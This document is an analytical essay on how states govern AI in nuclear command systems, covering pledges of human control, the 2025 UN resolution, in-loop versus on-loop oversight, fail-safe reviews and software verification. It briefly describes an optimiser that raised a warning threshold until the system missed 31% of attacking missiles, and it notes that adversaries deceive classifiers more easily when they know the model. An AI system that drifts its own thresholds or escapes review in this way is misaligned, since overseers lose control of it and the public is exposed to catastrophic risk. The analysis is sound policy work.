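In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. They promised that people would stay in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. According to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, they also promised procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. That second promise does not mention AI, but it would rule out using faster software to shorten a leader's deliberation. The paper is a political statement that no court can enforce.

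The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 has stricter wording. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases, for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. A later president can replace a posture review, because it is executive policy. The joint pledge, at least, has survived a change of president. In October 2025 the Trump administration joined France and Britain in repeating it at the United Nations, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025).

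The United States also tried to win wider support. Its February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI included the words on human control, but American officials removed them before the launch that November, saying that the subject needed "much more discussion". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason. Officials from states without nuclear weapons privately feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The words returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a summit on military AI in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

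China did join a narrower promise on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a statement, not a signed agreement, and it covers only the decision itself.

The US Congress has put a related principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, says that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. In 2023, members of Congress proposed a firmer bill that would have barred spending government money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", but it did not become law.

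### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over these systems. It also urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, despite the word "demands".

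The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to a United Nations press release, six states with nuclear weapons voted against (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapon state either abstained or voted against, so China must have abstained. India and Pakistan presumably did too, if RSIS counts them as nuclear weapon states.

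France explained the joint French, British and American vote by saying that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The criticism is fair. The text covers the risks of malfunctions, intrusion and misleading outputs, but it mentions benefits only for disarmament and risk reduction, not the possibility of fewer false alarms. Still, none of its demands would stop a state from using AI in a warning system. The three governments had already promised to do much of what it contains, so they seem to object to its emphasis, or to letting the Assembly set the terms.

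The US delegation gave a different reason for opposing a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the United States had supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI.

Some supporters also had reservations. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it voted yes "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". The same worry was one reason the wording was removed from the American declaration in 2023.

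### Treaty meetings in 2026

States without nuclear weapons also raised AI in papers for the 2026 NPT review conference. Austria and others warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation". The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states that campaigns for disarmament, listed design flaws, biased data and deliberate misuse among the dangers. These papers contain warnings and requests, but no commitments by nuclear-armed states.

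The NPT is a difficult forum for obtaining such commitments. Its review conferences work by consensus, and SIPRI noted in 2025 that they had not reached consensus since 2010. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also do not take part, so the five recognised nuclear weapon states may refuse limits that would not bind those four.

The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons has the opposite problem, because only states without them have joined. On 4 December 2026 its 75 parties ended a conference in New York, which no nuclear power attended, by calling for human control of nuclear weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). Talks the month before on autonomous weapons, which do not cover nuclear command, also produced little. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition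 from the United States, Russia and others weakened the agreement and left open whether any future rules would be binding.

### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

In October 2025 Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. There is no public sign that any of them had adopted one by December 2026. The main new evidence is the UN vote, but a state can vote against a resolution without declaring that machines should decide.

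Russia has come closest to stating a position. General Sergei Karakayev, who commands its land-based missiles, said in a December 2024 interview that for a decision to use nuclear weapons "replacing a human is currently impractical". He explained that Russia had not fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine tasks. The word "currently" allows for a change of position later, and a statement in an interview does not bind the government. Russia was reportedly reluctant when the United States sought a joint promise from the five recognised nuclear weapon states.

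India has published the structure of its nuclear command, in which only a political council, advised by an executive council, can authorise nuclear use. This implies that humans control the decision, but it does not show what software the advisers may rely on. Retired Indian military analysts have argued against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but they do not speak for the government.

Pakistan endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, so it has formally promised as much as Britain or France. That promise could be hard to keep during an attack. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time, an officer could do little more than accept or reject what a screen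 displayed.

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a policy on who controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would carry out the strike.

### In the loop and on the loop

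A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless that person intervenes. The difference matters most when nobody responds in time, because a system with a person on the loop will then act, while one with a person in the loop will not.

Suppose software produces 1,000 alerts, one of them real, and the officer on duty judges 80% of them in time and always correctly. If the officer is in the loop, no false alert goes any further, but the real one has a 20% chance of being held back. If the officer is on the loop, the real alert always gets through, along with about 200 false ones. Being on the loop may be acceptable for passing a report to the next command post, where somebody else will check it, but it would be reckless for launching a missile.

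Operators at American warning sites who must press a button before a warning message leaves the site are in the loop. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for a threat-detection engine allows a person to be in the loop, on the loop or outside it.

The boundary can also shift without anyone changing the design. The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that people who defer too readily to a machine can go from making decisions to merely observing them. An officer who approves every alert within two seconds is formally in the loop but adds almost no protection.

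For conventional weapons, the Pentagon asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2022 posture review sets a higher standard for nuclear weapons but does not define it. Critics of the phrase "in the loop" say it misleadingly suggests that someone steers a weapon all the way to its target, which is often impossible.

### What the promises reach

The table shows which of the main commitments apply to a classifier that raises the alarm, to software that ranks a leader's options, and to a system that changes after people have approved it.

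| Commitment | Legal force | Alarm classifier | Software that ranks options | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and American pledge, 2022 | Political promise | Probably, through "informing" | Probably, through "informing" | Not mentioned |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Executive policy | Probably, through "informing" | Probably, through "informing" | Not mentioned |
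| US-China statement, 2024 | Political statement | No | No | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act | Law, but a statement of policy | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Recommendation | Yes, if warning counts as part of the command system | Yes | Not mentioned |

"Informing" is the most important word in the 2022 pledge, because a warning clearly informs a president's decision. But nobody can approve every step that produces a warning, and software already sorts millions of pixels before an operator sees anything. Unless the United States has been breaking the pledge since it was made, "actions critical to informing" must mean something narrower, such as an officer's final assessment of the warning. On that reading, a program could delete a track it had classified as false without human approval. The deletion would be "critical" if the track was a missile,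 but nobody would know at the time whether it was.

The UN resolution avoids this difficulty by covering the whole command system, but states define that system differently. Su and colleagues report that the American definition includes monitoring the situation, while the Chinese term refers mainly to command-and-control software. China could accept the resolution in full and still consider its warning satellites exempt. "Oversight" is also a weak requirement, which a supervisor on the loop might satisfy.

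If software ranks twenty options and a president has time to read only three, the software has in effect eliminated the other seventeen. Yet such software seems compatible with every promise, because it leaves the choice with the leader. If there is time, a government could meet the 2022 pledge by having officials check the ranking before the president sees it.

No commitment mentions software that changes after approval. In the earlier worked example, an optimiser raised a warning threshold until the program missed 31% of attacking missiles instead of 2.3%. The government could have kept its promises while this happened, with an officer approving every alarm and a president keeping sole control of the launch decision.

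### Proposals for going further

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States began one in 2022. The article argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, for instance that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can validate them.

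A fail-safe review could cover all three kinds of software in the table, more than any existing promise does. Its main obstacle is timing. If reviewers return every five years and engineers release a new version every month, 59 of 60 versions go unreviewed. Reviewers would therefore have to examine how engineers approve changes, as well as the version in use when they visit. They would also need to understand both nuclear operations and machine learning, and according to the article, few people do.

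The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard risk framework for the United States. The Pentagon's nuclear policy officials, Strategic Command, the defence research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains the warheads would write it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it, with stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation. But Strategic Command would be judging software it wants to use, so the framework needs an assessor with no stake in the result. The proposed tests also concentrate on the faults of generative AI, such as invented facts, so they suit a chatbot that advises officers better than a classifier that sorts tracks. The memo sets no rule for when a changed system needs testing again.

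A February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists produced a broader list of options. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends a testing regime specific to nuclear systems, regular incident reports, and priority for less risky uses such as maintenance. It also recommends preventing "function creep", in which a tool approved for one job is gradually used for a more sensitive one. One panellist argued that delay can be useful because slow human channels leave room for diplomacy. That argument conflicts with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, which treats AI adoption as a race.

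SIPRI wants states to specify how much human control each system needs, beyond requiring a human "in the loop". It suggests a general promise from all nuclear-armed states, followed by limits for particular systems. Such a limit might allow software to label a track but not to delete it, or require a named officer to approve every new version of it. States have already done some of the work in talks on autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report summarising their views says that operators need enough information about a system's capabilities, and must be able to modify its objectives and switch it off. An officer whose program updated itself overnight would not have enough information about its capabilities.

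Su and colleagues suggest more specific measures, including a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they think no state yet operates. The ban would probably have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, or a government could evade it by relabelling them. They also suggest an emergency shutdown mechanism. This would work well for an automated launcher, but a state that shut down its warning program during an attack would be blind unless an older version was ready to take over.

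*AI and Nuclear Command*, published in Arms Control Today in November 2026, also argues that general promises are not enough and that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Cooperation is the difficult part, because talks among the five recognised nuclear weapon states stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and each state would want to know whether the others were complying with any agreement.

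### Checking secret software

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large physical objects, but they cannot tell from outside whether a warning centre's computers run written rules or a neural network. SIPRI points out that it is even harder to establish how much a program influenced a decision, or what the people involved did. It calls the access needed for verification "practically impossible", even between cooperating states.

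A rival that had seen the program could deceive it more easily, because most deceptions of classifiers work much better when the attacker knows the model. An inspection would also cover only one moment, and a government could install different software an hour after the inspectors left.

Checks within one country are much easier. Engineers can calculate a cryptographic hash of an approved program, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one value in the file. Reviewers can later compare it with the fingerprint of the program in use. Sending the fingerprint to a rival would prove little, because the rival could not confirm which program the computers were running. A fingerprint also wouldn't help much with a self-updating system, because it would change at every update.

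A promise to keep the launch decision in human hands may be worth making even if rivals cannot verify it. A defence ministry can write it into contracts, and officers can cite it when they refuse a new feature. Governments also have their own reasons to want human control, so they have less motive to cheat than they would under a limit on warheads. The motive to cheat grows when they fear losing their weapons in a first strike.

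Rules about behaviour partly avoid the problem, because a rival can observe behaviour. Su and colleagues suggest the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as a model, which regulated how US and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved near each other. A modern version might limit how uncrewed submarines approach another state's missile submarines, but it could not reveal what happens inside a warning centre.

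### Whether limits would block better warnings

Nuclear-armed states may see limits on AI as a threat to deterrence, and the joint explanation of the 2025 vote reflects a related concern about losing AI's benefits. Even supporters of limits accept that AI has some benefits. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto acknowledged that AI could identify threats more accurately but warned that its speed could leave leaders less time.

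The objection is strongest against a rule that a person must look at every track. American operators would still have to dismiss all the false tracks that the Space Force's new software is meant to remove. Tired operators make mistakes too, so the rule could make warnings worse. A rule that lets software hide tracks only if it records them and checks them against other evidence would keep most of the software's benefit.

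The objection is much weaker against a rule that people must approve every new version, because such a rule delays improvements but does not forbid them. The added risk from the delay is easy to estimate. If serious false alarms occur once a decade and an update would halve that rate, a three-month review adds about a 1 in 80 chance of a false alarm that the update would have prevented. But a review may also stop a harmful update, as the automatic check did in the earlier computer-security experiment.
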